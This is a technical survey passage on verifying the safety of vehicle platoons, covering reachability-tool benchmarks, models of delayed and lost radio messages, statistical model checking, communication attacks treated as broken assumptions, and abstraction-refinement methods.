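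An inductive invariant can also cover all time. For continuous motion, a program can search for a barrier certificate without dividing time into steps. A barrier certificate is a function whose values define a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones that no motion from the starting states can cross.

### Results for linear systems

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers the linear-dynamics part of the ARCH competition. Two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, took part and ran on the same machine. The table lists some of their run times in seconds.

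| Model | Continuous variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in a block | 125 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Heat in a block | 1,000 | 3.04 | 2.60 |
| Heat in a block | 8,000 | 21.8 | no result |
| Heat in a block | 125,000 | 1,193 | no result |
| Heat in a block | 1,000,000 | no result | no result |
| Random system | 50 | 0.42 | 14.65 |
| Random system | 500 | 7.77 | no result |
| Random system | 5,000 | 26.70 | no result |
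| Spacecraft, abort at minute 120 | 4 | 10.94 | 1.17 |
| Spacecraft, abort at any time up to minute 240 | 4 | 239 | no result |
| Powertrain with play in its gears | 51 | 227 | 0.009 |

The heat model divides a block into a grid and has one variable for the temperature at each grid point. It has no mode switches or inputs, and the property concerns only the temperature at the centre, which suits support functions. JuliaReach also solved the 125,000-variable version, in 3,180 seconds, but only in discrete time, which ignores what happens between time steps.

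Storing a full matrix for a million variables would take eight terabytes. Some methods can still handle systems of this size. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018), the source of the heat model, handles much larger ones.

The random systems are a fairer test of what an ordinary user could expect, because the organisers generated them on the competition server and developers could not tune their tools to them. The organisers also placed the unsafe states close to the reachable ones. CORA solved all six systems, including the largest, with 5,000 variables. It took 37 seconds on the system with 100 variables, longer than on the one with 5,000, so difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of variables. JuliaReach crashed on the 100-variable system. All the random systems are strongly damped, which probably helps because old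 errors shrink along with the reachable set.

Inputs that can change at any moment, such as the lead car's acceleration in a platoon, make the reachable states harder to compute. For a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach took 3.74 seconds when the force on the beam was uncertain but constant, and 869 seconds when it could vary. CORA's time rose from 37 to 68 seconds.

The spacecraft model has only four variables, but it switches between approaching a target, attempting to dock and aborting. CORA took 11 seconds when the abort came at a known time and 239 seconds when it could come at any time in the first four hours. The longer time is about nine times what CORA needed for a 5,000-variable model without switching. Because the abort time is uncertain, a large set of states can switch to aborting, over many time steps.

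A model that switches often can still be quick to check. Althoff and colleagues include a model of an electric car brake whose controller makes 1,001 jumps in a tenth of a second. JuliaReach checked it in 0.1 seconds because it has a special method for jumps that depend only on a clock. CORA took 23 seconds. The two tools differ even more on the powertrain model, so a long time for one tool does not prove that a model is hard to check. The competition also includes a three-vehicle platoon that can lose its radio link, which raises separate questions about communication.

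### Results for nonlinear systems

A third *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), covers nonlinear dynamics with six tools and seven models. One model is a single car that follows a planned path through recorded traffic, with errors in its measurements and disturbances to its steering and acceleration. JuliaReach verified it in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573. JuliaReach assumed that each disturbance stays constant throughout the run, so its result covers fewer behaviours than those of the other two tools.

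A larger starting set can make the computation much slower. In a chemical model with seven variables, the organisers widened every variable's starting range tenfold. DynIbex split the larger set into 64 pieces, and its run time rose from 12 to 1,820 seconds. CORA's rose from 9 to 248 seconds, while JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models, stayed at about one second. A platoon model that allows many starting speeds and gaps will have the same problem.

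A nonlinear version of the spacecraft model shows why merging is necessary. The spacecraft may abort at any time between minutes 120 and 150. CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex finished in 37 to 141 seconds, but Ariadne did not finish because it cannot merge sets after a jump, and the number of sets it had to follow became too large.

Two other tools proved properties for all time. PRoTECT took 4.4 seconds to find a barrier certificate for the seven-variable model, which the set-based tools analyzed for only 20 time units. For another chemical reaction, the theorem prover KeYmaera X proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum of three concentrations stays constant for any reaction rates. The set-based tools took between 25 and 6,432 seconds to bound that sum at a single moment for one choice of rates. But such proofs depend on finding the right invariant, and KeYmaera X produced no proof for the spacecraft.

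### Verse: vehicles that carry their own decision code

Most of these tools need an engineer to write out the modes, guards and resets by hand. In a platoon, this information is already in each vehicle's software. In an earlier paper, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced Verse, a tool that extracts it from code. The engineer writes each vehicle's decision rules in a subset of Python. For example, a rule might tell a car to move to the left lane if it is cruising and another car is 6 to 8 metres ahead in the same lane. Verse turns the condition into a guard and the command into a change of mode. A separate map determines which lane changes are possible, and a sensor function determines what each vehicle can observe. If the sensor is noisy, Verse allows a jump when any reading within the error range would satisfy the guard.

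Verse then builds a tree in which each node contains a box of possible states and the current mode of every vehicle. Verse moves all the vehicles forward by one time step, checks their guards, and adds a branch for every mode change that could occur. It never builds the product automaton, because it considers only the combinations of modes that the vehicles reach.

In the largest example in both papers, seven cars drive on a five-lane road and pass through 37 combinations of modes. The check took 323 seconds in 2023 and 90 seconds on a different machine in 2026. Only three of the seven cars react to others, according to *Parallelization and Incremental Algorithms in the Verse Hybrid System Verification Library* (Zhu, 2023). In another example, Verse found three cars safe on straight lanes. The researchers then changed one line of code to put the same cars on curved lanes, and Verse reported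 a possible violation of the required distance.

The guarantee depends on how Verse computes the motion. Verse treats each vehicle's dynamics as a simulator whose equations it does not have access to. Its usual method, DryVR, which Li and colleagues describe as statistical, estimates from sample simulations how far apart nearby runs can drift. If the samples miss the worst case, the computed set may be too small, so a "safe" result is weaker evidence than one that CORA derives from the equations.

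Looser sets also create extra branches because they overlap more guards. In one three-car scenario, Verse explored 7 mode combinations in 41 seconds with DryVR, and 49 in 2,003 seconds with a less precise method.

Zhu sped up the search by running separate branches on different processor cores. For nine cars at an intersection, this reduced the time from 670 to 155 seconds. Zhu stopped at nine because larger cases took hours. The thesis also reports 12 cars in eight and a half minutes, but that was a simulation from a single starting state and proves nothing about others. Zhu also reused results from earlier runs, which reduced the time for an identical repeat from 106 to 24 seconds. Designers change the code far more often than they repeat a check unchanged, though, and after a change to one car's decision code, reuse saved only 5 seconds out of 153.

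The 2026 paper tests Verse on a braking platoon. The lead vehicle brakes at the start, and each follower brakes when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. No vehicle may come within 1 metre of the one in front. Every vehicle has three modes: cruise, brake and stopped.

| Vehicles | Combined modes | Visited by Verse | Verse, seconds | JuliaReach, seconds | Smallest gap, Verse | Smallest gap, JuliaReach |
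|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1.84 | 77.5 | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 6.22 | 242.6 | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 81 | 11 | 21.50 | 446.8 | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Li and colleagues put the true gap between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. Verse is 21 to 42 times as fast as JuliaReach, but the gap it can guarantee falls by about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle. Its boxes do not record how a vehicle's position depends on when it braked, so uncertainty accumulates from each vehicle to the one behind it. If the trend continued, Verse could guarantee only about 0.8 metres for five vehicles. It would then report a possible violation even though the vehicles actually stay more than 11 metres apart.

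In Verse, vehicles can affect each other only when one of them changes mode. Between mode changes, each vehicle's motion depends only on its own state, so Verse cannot express a control law like that of the San Diego cars, which responded continuously to the cars ahead.

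## Modelling messages that arrive late or are lost

The San Diego cars relied on speeds and accelerations that reached them by radio 50 times a second. To verify such a platoon, an engineer has to choose which radio failures to model. The proof covers only those failures, but a more realistic channel usually adds modes or variables to a product automaton that is already large.

### Messages that arrive instantly

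In the simplest model, the sender and receiver share an event and jump together, like Henzinger's train and gate, with no channel that could delay or lose the message. Campbell and colleagues describe platoon protocols this way in the π-calculus, a notation for processes that exchange messages over named channels. A process can also send the name of a channel, so two cars can set up a private channel during a merge and no third car can take a message meant for one of them.

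A model that delivers messages instantly needs no state for messages in transit, but it can't represent late or lost ones. For example, the joining car started its lane change 7 seconds after the leader sent permission. The model would still include the collision if the car spent those 7 seconds matching its speed to the platoon's, but not if the permission arrived late.

A shared event also makes the sender wait until the receiver is ready, whereas a real radio transmits without waiting. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, offers broadcast events that never block the sender. These model radio more closely, but they still arrive instantly.

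### What a delay costs

A channel with bounded delay is a small timed automaton. Sending a message resets a clock and takes the channel from "empty" to "in transit". The guard for delivery requires the clock to have reached the minimum delay, and the mode invariant forces delivery by the maximum. Each message in transit needs its own clock, and the channel must also store its contents.

Delayed control data are harder to model. If a follower reacts now to the speed the car ahead had a fifth of a second ago, the present positions and speeds no longer determine what happens next. The state has to include the lead car's speed at every moment of the last fifth of a second, which is infinitely many values. Tools that compute reachable sets work with finitely many variables, so the modeller has to approximate this history.

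When a follower is closing on the vehicle ahead at speed c, a delay τ shrinks the gap by cτ before the follower reacts. At 3 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds shrinks the gap by 30 centimetres.

In an emergency stop, the same delay reduces the gap much more. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower starts braking 0.1 seconds late. The gap shrinks by only 3 centimetres during the delay, but the follower is now 0.6 metres per second faster than the car ahead. Both cars then slow down at the same rate, so this difference remains until the front car stops 4.9 seconds later, and the gap shrinks by another 2.94 metres. The follower takes 0.1 seconds more to stop and travels a last 3 centimetres. In total the gap shrinks by 3 metres, which is the original speed times the delay. With the San Diego gap of 6.5 metres, cars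 that relied on radio alone could tolerate a delay of about 0.22 seconds.

The interval between messages also counts as delay, because a car that brakes just after transmitting can't report it until its next message. *Controlling Communications Quality in V2V Platooning* (2024) simulates vehicles that send a message every 100 milliseconds, following a European standard. At 30 metres per second, a car can travel 3 metres in that interval, compared with 0.6 metres in the San Diego cars' 20 milliseconds.

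Old data can also make the control law unstable. Suppose a controller corrects an error x at a rate proportional to its value τ seconds ago, so x'(t) = −γx(t − τ). The error dies out only if γτ is less than π/2. With longer delays, the controller keeps correcting errors that have already changed sign, and the oscillations grow. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) gives a limit of this form on the delay, about 238 milliseconds in its example. It also derives a stricter test for random delays. Passing the test guarantees that spacing errors shrink on average from each car to the next. In 100 simulated runs with 15 followers, errors shrank under light delays, which passed the test, and grew under heavy ones. They also shrank under moderate delays that failed the test, so the test is conservative.

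A model with a bounded delay still assumes that every message arrives.

### Regular updates that may be lost

Platoon cars send data at regular intervals, and a receiver that misses an update can keep using the previous one. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (Chen and Cetinkaya, 2025) models ten cars this way. Every 0.1 seconds, each car sends its desired acceleration to the car behind, which stores the value until the next message gets through. In this model, a car does not need the radio to know the gap and closing speed, so it can still react to the car ahead when it misses messages.

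This channel adds one stored value for each quantity on each link, and a clock for the sending interval. If the modeller limits how many messages in a row can be lost, the channel also needs a counter. With at most ℓ losses in a row and a sending interval T, the stored value is never more than (ℓ + 1)T old.

Chen and Cetinkaya tested a pattern in which seven messages fail after each success, so the stored value can be 0.8 seconds old. By the braking calculation above, cars that relied on radio alone would need 24 metres between them at 30 metres per second. The simulated cars started 18.3 metres apart, and whether they collided depended on the control law's weights on the spacing error, k_p, and on its rate of change, k_d. They collided with k_p = 0.2 and k_d = 0.7, although these values meet the condition for string stability, which means that disturbances do not grow from car to car. A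 larger k_d and a smaller k_p usually left more room between the cars.

These collisions happened without hard braking. The lead car slowed at no more than about 1.2 metres per second squared, though the cars in the model also responded slowly to commands.

The simulation's time steps are short enough that no gap can change by more than 1 metre between two computed moments. If the smallest computed gap is above 1 metre, the cars therefore do not collide in that run, but they could still collide under a different pattern of losses. In the seven-loss pattern, all cars receive and miss messages at the same moments, so this pattern does not cover cases where one link fails while the others work. To cover every pattern within the limit, a model has to let each message succeed or fail freely, as Brieger and colleagues do in their proof for a convoy with lossy communication.

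### The platoon benchmark: connected or disconnected

A model of longer outages can leave out individual messages and give the platoon two modes, connected and disconnected, each with its own control law. The ARCH competition's platoon benchmark does this. It comes from *Networked Cooperative Platoon of Vehicles for Testing Methods and Verification Tools* (Ben Makhlouf and Kowalewski, 2015).

Three automated trucks follow a leader with a human driver. Each truck has three variables: its spacing error e (the actual gap minus the planned gap), the rate at which e changes, and its acceleration a. That makes nine variables in all. They obey

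eᵢ'' = aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ and aᵢ' = (uᵢ − aᵢ)/0.5

where uᵢ is the acceleration that truck i's controller requests and a₀ is the leader's acceleration. The leader's acceleration can vary freely between −9 and 1 metres per second squared. In connected mode, each controller uses all nine variables. In disconnected mode it is supposed to use only the three that the truck measures itself.

The trucks touch when a spacing error reaches minus the planned gap. The safety property is therefore that no error falls below −d, where d is 50, 42 or 30 metres. The property is harder to prove for smaller d.

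Althoff and colleagues used three rules for switching in the 2026 competition. Under arbitrary switching, the link can fail and return at any moment, any number of times. Under fixed switching, it fails after 5 seconds, returns after another 5, and so on. In the third version, it fails between 10 and 20 seconds after it was last restored and returns within 20 seconds. The second and third rules need a clock. These are the run times in seconds:

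| Switching | Period covered | d | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 20 s | 50 m | 7.77 | 22.01 |
| Arbitrary | 20 s | 42 m | 25.02 | 180 |
| Fixed times | 20 s | 42 m | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| Fixed times | 20 s | 30 m | 4.03 | 62.82 |
| Within time windows | unlimited | 50 m | 162 | no result |

With arbitrary switching, a tool cannot follow the jumps one by one, because any number of them can occur within a single time step. Both tools replaced the two modes with a single continuous system with uncertain coefficients that covers both control laws and any switching between them. This over-approximation removes the jumps, but proving a smaller distance requires more precise sets. To prove 42 metres instead of 50, CORA used a time step less than half as long and a limit of twice as many generators in its zonotopes.

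For the unlimited period, CORA enlarged the reachable set slightly at 50 seconds and checked that the trucks' later states came back inside it.

A planned gap of 30 to 50 metres is several times what the San Diego cars used. The disconnected control law explains much of this. For the first truck it is

a₁' = 1.605e₁ + 4.868e₁' − 3.575a₁

If the leader keeps braking at 9 metres per second squared, the truck settles at the same deceleration with a constant gap, so a₁ = −9 and e₁' = 0. The equation then holds only if e₁ is about −20, which means the first gap must shrink by about 20 metres before the controller commands enough braking. Unlike the San Diego cars, the trucks do not receive the leader's acceleration by radio, even in connected mode.

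The model also has no variable for the trucks' actual speed, so in the model the leader can brake at full force for the whole 20 seconds. A real truck at 25 metres per second would stop in 2.8 seconds, and by then the first gap would have shrunk by about 13 metres. Some of the required distance is therefore needed only because the model allows motion that no truck can perform.

The computed safe gaps also depend on how a tool represents sets. In 2015, Ben Makhlouf and Kowalewski computed gaps of 25, 25 and 10 metres with zonotopes, but 30, 30 and 16 metres with support functions.

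The benchmark is too optimistic in other respects. The trucks change control law at the exact moment the link fails, whereas a real truck keeps using old values until it detects that messages have stopped. The two modes also leave out partial failures. Three trucks have six one-way links between them, so there are 64 combinations of working and broken links.

The 2015 paper also appears to contain an error. The matrix it prints for total loss of communication leaves the third truck's control law unchanged, so that truck still uses data from the other two. The 2026 report does not reprint the matrices. If the tools used the matrix as printed, their results do not cover a total loss of communication.

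### Random loss and statistical model checking

In a random channel, each message is lost with probability p, usually independently of the others. This adds no state to the model beyond the stored values. There is always some chance that the next hundred messages will all be lost, so unless the cars are safe without radio, an engineer can't prove that they will never collide and can only work out how likely a collision is.

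Treating message losses as independent is a strong assumption. If each message independently has a one in ten chance of being lost, the probability of losing ten in a row is one in ten billion. But if a passing lorry blocks the signal for a second, all ten fail together. A model with independent losses can match the measured average loss rate and still give long silences a probability close to zero.

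Chen and Cetinkaya also simulated random losses, with 100 runs for each value of p between 0.6 and 0.9. The smallest gap fell sharply once p passed 0.7, and at 0.82 about a quarter of the runs ended in a collision. They ran 10,000 simulations with a better control setting and p = 0.8. The gaps typically stayed above 8 metres, but a few runs ended in collisions that a set of only 100 runs could easily have missed.

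Statistical model checking uses such counts to bound the probability that a property holds. The program simulates many random runs, checks the property on each, and returns an interval for that probability. A confidence of 97% means that, if the procedure were repeated many times, at least 97% of the intervals would contain the true probability. Adding cars makes each run slower to simulate but does not increase the number of runs needed for a given precision, so the method avoids the product automaton's exponential growth.

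Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain how many runs this takes. To estimate any probability to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, it is enough to do

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.03, that is 2,334. They recommend a more economical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they say guarantees the stated confidence for every true probability. When all k runs succeed, its lower end is (δ/2)^(1/k).

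In *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026) applied the method at the University of Pisa with UPPAAL's statistical extension. The platoon has a leader and three followers. The cars start at rest, 20 metres apart, and the followers join after 3, 6 and 9 seconds. The first follower leaves after 60 seconds, and the car behind it then follows the leader. The leader repeatedly speeds up, cruises and slows down for random lengths of time. The model includes tyre slip, which limits how much force a wheel can put on the road. The researchers tested combinations of four road surfaces, three planned distances and four limits on engine torque. Each run simulated 300 seconds, and the confidence level was 97%.

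On dry asphalt, all 138 runs were free of collisions for every distance and torque limit. On ice, with a planned distance of 15 metres and a limit of 300 newton-metres, only 459 of 1,271 runs (36.1%) were free of collisions. Most of the collisions were between the last two cars. The interval printed for this result, 30% to 36%, does not quite contain the observed rate. A Clopper–Pearson interval would run from about 33% to 39%.

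Avoiding collisions was also easier than keeping the right distance. All three average gaps stayed within 10% of the plan only at 20 metres on dry asphalt with the highest torque limit.

With δ = 0.03, the formula gives 138 as the smallest number of successful runs that brings the lower end of the interval to 0.97. The result on dry asphalt therefore means that the chance of a collision in a 300-second trip is probably no more than 3%. A platoon that had a collision on 3% of its trips would be far too dangerous to use, and 138 collision-free runs are not enough to rule out that rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 4.2 million runs without a collision.

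The number of runs also varied with the outcome, which suggests that the tool stopped as soon as the interval was narrow enough. Budde and colleagues warn that stopping this way can produce wrong intervals more often than the stated confidence allows, even when the method for computing each interval is correct.

More simulation runs would not fix a model that leaves out the dangerous cases. The leader in the Pisa study never brakes harder than 0.25 metres per second squared, while the leader in the ARCH benchmark can brake at 9. The Pisa model also assumes that messages arrive instantly and are never lost, so the estimated probability is for gentle driving with perfect radio. Bernardeschi and colleagues say that the model could be extended with delays and losses. A proof by reachability would cover every choice the leader could make, including the rare one that causes a crash. Statistical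 model checking, like ordinary random simulation, would very probably miss the collision in the two-car design with e = 0.9.

### Attacks as broken assumptions

Every channel model assumes something about how badly the radio can perform, and an attacker may be able to break that assumption. Jamming, which blocks the radio with interference, makes losses last longer and occur at the worst moments. It therefore breaks any limit on consecutive losses and invalidates estimates that treat losses as independent. The arbitrary-switching version of the ARCH benchmark already allows for a jammer that turns the whole link on and off at will, as long as the trucks detect each change immediately.

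False messages are a different problem because the link appears to work. The model represents the received value as the true value plus an error that the attacker chooses. If the error has a known limit, a tool can treat it like a sensor error and compute the reachable set as before. If it has no known limit, the attacker can make a controller that trusts the message do anything within the car's physical limits.

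*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) falls between these. It sets no limit on how large the false part of a message can become, but assumes that its rate of change has a finite limit, which the designers need not know. An attack that starts with a sudden jump mid-journey would break this assumption.

The Pisa group studied false data statistically in an earlier paper, *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2025). Here a remote server controls three followers, and each message takes a random time to arrive, 33 milliseconds on average. One follower reports false values for its position, speed and acceleration. These values are consistent with one another, so a simple comparison would not expose them. In one simulated attack, the car gradually closed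 up and hit the leader. With the sign of the error reversed, the car kept falling further behind without a crash. Very small errors had little effect on the gaps in the first ten seconds.

These results apply to the attacks the researchers modelled. Bernardeschi and colleagues also point out that a very unlikely attack may not occur in any simulated run, so it makes more sense to assume the attack and examine what follows than to give it a small probability. An attacker who knows the system will choose the most harmful error, however rarely it would occur by chance.

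Other work tries to detect attacks while the cars are driving. *The approach*, from the FORESEEN project, which also funded the Pisa studies, describes building formal models from simulated journeys and using model checking to find the patterns that attacks leave in them. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) constructs several versions of a controller, each needing a different set of sensor readings and radio data. When the car detects an attack, it switches to a version that does not use the affected data. Each version adds a mode, and the method can work only while at least one version has all its data intact. A safety proof would also have to cover the time between the first false value and the switch, when the car is acting on bad data.

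## Replacing continuous motion with a simpler model

An engineer can often avoid computing the reachable set of a detailed model by proving safety for a simpler one. The result applies to the detailed model only if the simpler model can match all of the detailed model's behaviors.

### Simulation relations

*Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) describes a detailed (concrete) system and a simpler (abstract) one in the same terms. Each has states, starting states, labelled steps between states, and an observation for every state. In a vehicle model, a step is either a jump, labelled with its event, or a period of continuous motion, labelled with its duration. The observation contains the quantities used in the property being verified, such as the gap between two cars.

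A simulation relation is a set of pairs (c, a), each made of a concrete and an abstract state, that satisfies two conditions:

- c and a have the same observation;
- for every step from c to some c′, the abstract system has a step with the same label from a to some a′, and (c′, a′) is also in the relation.

The abstract system simulates the concrete one if the relation pairs every concrete starting state with an abstract starting state.

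Every concrete run c₀, c₁, c₂, … then has a matching abstract run with the same observations. The relation pairs c₀ with an abstract starting state a₀. The step from c₀ to c₁ has a matching step from a₀ to some a₁ that is paired with c₁, and the argument repeats from there. A collision in the concrete run would therefore also appear in the abstract run, so if no abstract run contains a collision, no concrete run does. The same argument works for any property that all runs must have, as long as it depends only on the observations.

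Proving that some run of the abstract model reaches a goal does not prove that the real system can reach it. Suppose the abstract model lets a gap grow at up to 3 metres per second, while the real follower can manage only 1. The gap can reach 15 metres in 5 seconds in the abstract model, but the real car needs 15 seconds. "The gap can open to 15 metres within 10 seconds" is therefore true of the abstract model and false of the car. The definition of abstraction allows this mismatch because it does not require the concrete system to match the abstract model's steps.

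If the matching works in both directions, the relation is a bisimulation, and both kinds of property carry over.

### Regions and predicates

The regions that make reachability decidable for timed automata form a finite bisimulation. Suppose a model compares its clocks only with whole numbers up to 10. Two sets of clock readings belong to the same region if they agree on three things:

- which clocks have passed 10, and the whole-number part of every other clock;
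- which of those other clocks are exactly at a whole number;
- the order of their fractional parts.

The first two determine which guards hold. The third determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. With readings of 3.2 and 5.7, the second clock reaches 6 before the first reaches 4, and with 3.7 and 5.2 the order is reversed. Two states with the same mode and region can therefore make the same jumps and pass through the same regions as time passes, although not after the same delays. The steps of this bisimulation record that time passes but not how much.

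One clock has 22 regions: the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10, the ten intervals between them, and everything above 10. Two clocks have 684 regions, three have 29,848, and eight have about 125 trillion. Each count is then multiplied by the number of modes. Tools such as UPPAAL therefore work with larger sets that can each cover many regions.

Regions require every variable to be a clock. Gaps and speeds are not clocks, so the engineer has to choose how to divide the states. One way is predicate abstraction, which starts from a list of yes-or-no conditions on the variables, called predicates, such as g ≥ 1. The beliefs of an agent program, such as "the gap is open", can also serve as predicates. An abstract state is a mode together with an answer for each predicate. The program that builds the abstraction adds a step between two abstract states if any concrete state in the first has a step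 to a concrete state in the second. If it cannot determine whether such a step exists, it adds one anyway, because extra steps only enlarge the over-approximation.

With k predicates, each mode splits into as many as 2ᵏ abstract states. Eight two-mode cars with two predicates each can together have 16.8 million abstract states. This number depends on the number of predicates, not directly on the number of variables, but a proof about eight gaps usually needs at least one predicate per gap.

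### Bounds in place of equations

An engineer can also keep the variables and simplify how they change. Suppose a controller steers the gap g towards 6 metres, so that g changes at (6 − g)/2 metres per second. For gaps between 2 and 10 metres, this rate lies between −2 and 2. An abstract model that keeps only those two bounds allows the gap to shrink from 10 metres to 2 in four seconds and keep shrinking.

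Splitting the range at 6 metres removes the problem. Below 6 metres, the gap's rate of change lies between 0 and 2, so the gap cannot shrink. Above 6 metres, the rate lies between −2 and 0. A gap that starts at 2 metres or more now stays at 2 metres or more, as it does under the real controller. The abstract model has two modes instead of one, and its rates have constant bounds, so a tool such as PHAVer can analyse it.

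This construction requires guaranteed bounds on the rates in every piece. Dividing each of n variables into p intervals produces pⁿ pieces, so using ten intervals for each of the nine variables in the three-truck platoon benchmark would produce a billion. Most of them would probably be irrelevant to any collision, which is a reason to start with a coarse model and divide it only where a proof fails.

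### Counterexample-guided refinement

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this. *Bottoms Up for CHCs* (2024), which applies it to software, describes a loop between an abstractor, which searches the abstract model, and a refiner, which examines what the abstractor finds. With predicates, the loop runs as follows:

1. Build the abstract model from the current predicates.
2. Search it for a path from a starting state to a bad state. If there is none, stop and report that the system is safe.
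3. Check whether the concrete system can follow the path. If it can, stop and report the violation.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Find where the concrete system can no longer follow the path, add a predicate that rules it out, and return to step 1.

The two-car model with e = 2 needs only one refinement. The first abstraction keeps the modes and discards the gap, leaving two states, *cruise* and *recover*. *Cruise* contains no collision because its mode invariant is g ≥ 1. *Recover* has no mode invariant, so it includes every gap, even those at or below 0. The abstract model therefore allows a run that starts in *cruise*, jumps to *recover* and ends in a collision.

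The refiner checks this path against the real rates. The gap is at least 1 at the jump and then grows at a rate of at least 1, so it cannot reach 0 and the counterexample is spurious. The predicate g ≥ 1 separates the gaps the cars can have in *recover* from those at which they touch.

*Recover* now splits into two abstract states, one with g ≥ 1 and one with g < 1. *Cruise* does not split, because its mode invariant already excludes g < 1. The jump from *cruise* leaves the gap unchanged, so it leads to the *recover* state with g ≥ 1. No step leads from there to the state with g < 1, because the gap only grows. All collisions lie in the state with g < 1, which the cars cannot reach if they start at least 1 apart, so the loop stops and reports that the system is safe. Refinement has produced the inductive invariant that a person had to notice in the hand proof.

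With e = 0.9, the abstractor finds the same path in the first round, but this time the path is the real collision found earlier, so the loop stops and reports it.

Refinement can also add information other than predicates. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) distinguishes methods that split abstract states from methods that start with a few components and add others when a counterexample requires it. For a platoon, the second approach could begin with two neighbouring cars and include a third only if the proof fails without it. *Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* proposes a loop that replaces nonlinear motion with successively tighter linear models. It checks counterexamples using numerical simulation and linear programming, and can sometimes confirm a violation before the loop finishes.

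The loop may never finish. Reachability is undecidable for most hybrid automata, so no way of choosing predicates can make the loop stop with the right answer every time. It can also run forever on an easy problem if the refiner chooses poor predicates. Suppose a car starts at a distance g of 1 metre from an obstacle and each manoeuvre halves g, so the car never touches the obstacle. A refiner that adds the predicate g ≥ 0.5 rules out a spurious collision after one manoeuvre, but the abstractor then finds one after two. Adding g ≥ 0.25 postpones the spurious collision to the third manoeuvre, and the loop can continue this way forever. The predicate g > 0 would be enough to prove that the car never collides, because half of a positive distance is still positive.

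The check in step 3 can also fail. When the motion is too complicated to analyse exactly, the program may be unable to determine whether a counterexample is real.

### Approximate bisimulation

Exact matching is a strict requirement for continuous motion. A model that rounds every gap to the nearest 10 centimetres does not have exactly the same observations as the real cars, even if it is never more than a few centimetres wrong. Girard and Pappas therefore require only that the observations of paired states differ by at most δ. The rest of the definition stays the same, and an approximate bisimulation still requires matching in both directions.

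The proof that safety carries over changes little. Every concrete run has an abstract run that stays within δ of it, so every observation the concrete system can produce lies within δ of one the abstract system can produce. Girard and Pappas conclude that the concrete system is safe if the abstract reachable set is more than δ away from the unsafe set. In practice, the engineer enlarges the unsafe set by δ. If cars collide at g ≤ 0 and δ is 0.3 metres, the proof must show that the abstract gap stays above 0.3 metres. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) applies the same test to hybrid models written in a process language. To design a controller, *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) shrinks the safe set instead.

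A small example shows where δ comes from. Suppose a controller halves the spacing error d at every step and the car ahead adds a disturbance w, so the next error is 0.5d + w. The abstract model follows the same rule but rounds the result to the nearest multiple of η. Each step halves the existing difference between the two models, and rounding adds at most η/2. If the difference starts at or below η, it stays there, because η/2 + η/2 = η. A grid of 10 centimetres therefore gives δ = 10 centimetres, however long the journey.

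If the controller keeps a fraction r of the error at each step, the bound becomes η/(2(1 − r)). With the same grid and r = 0.9, the bound is 50 centimetres. If r = 1, the controller does not reduce earlier differences, and after 100 steps the models can be 5 metres apart.

A system is incrementally input-to-state stable if runs with nearby starting states and inputs stay close, and the effect of different starting states dies out. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) notes that an algorithm can construct a finite abstraction of such a system with any chosen error. A car's position on the road lacks this property, because two cars that start 10 metres apart and drive at the same constant speed stay 10 metres apart. The method therefore suits spacing errors under feedback control better than raw positions.

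Computing the smallest δ is rarely practical, because the natural algorithm may never finish on an infinite system. A bisimulation function gives an upper bound instead. Its value for a concrete state and an abstract state is at least the distance between their observations, and does not increase when the two systems make matching moves. *A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) explains how to combine such functions for connected systems.

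The abstract system does not have to be finite. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016) replaces a linear system with one that has fewer variables and computes a separate error bound for each output. An engineer can reduce the number of variables first and then build a grid, because the error bounds for successive approximations add up to a bound on the total error.

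The size of the grid limits the method, because a model with n variables and 100 values per variable has 100ⁿ abstract states. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs as well. They also distinguish complete abstractions, which have a suitable controller exactly when the original system has one, from sound abstractions, where failing to find a controller does not prove that the original system has none.

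### Finite abstractions of networks

Building a small grid for each component avoids building one enormous grid for the whole system. Girard and Pappas proved that when systems synchronise on common events, their approximations can be composed to approximate the combined system. Vehicles in a platoon also affect each other continuously, so an error in one car's abstraction acts as a disturbance on its neighbour.

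Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, give a condition under which these errors stay bounded. In their proof, if each component's abstraction has an error of at most ε, the values a component receives from its neighbours may be wrong by up to 3ε, leaving aside errors in rounding the inputs. The condition is

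β(ε) + γ(3ε) ≤ ε

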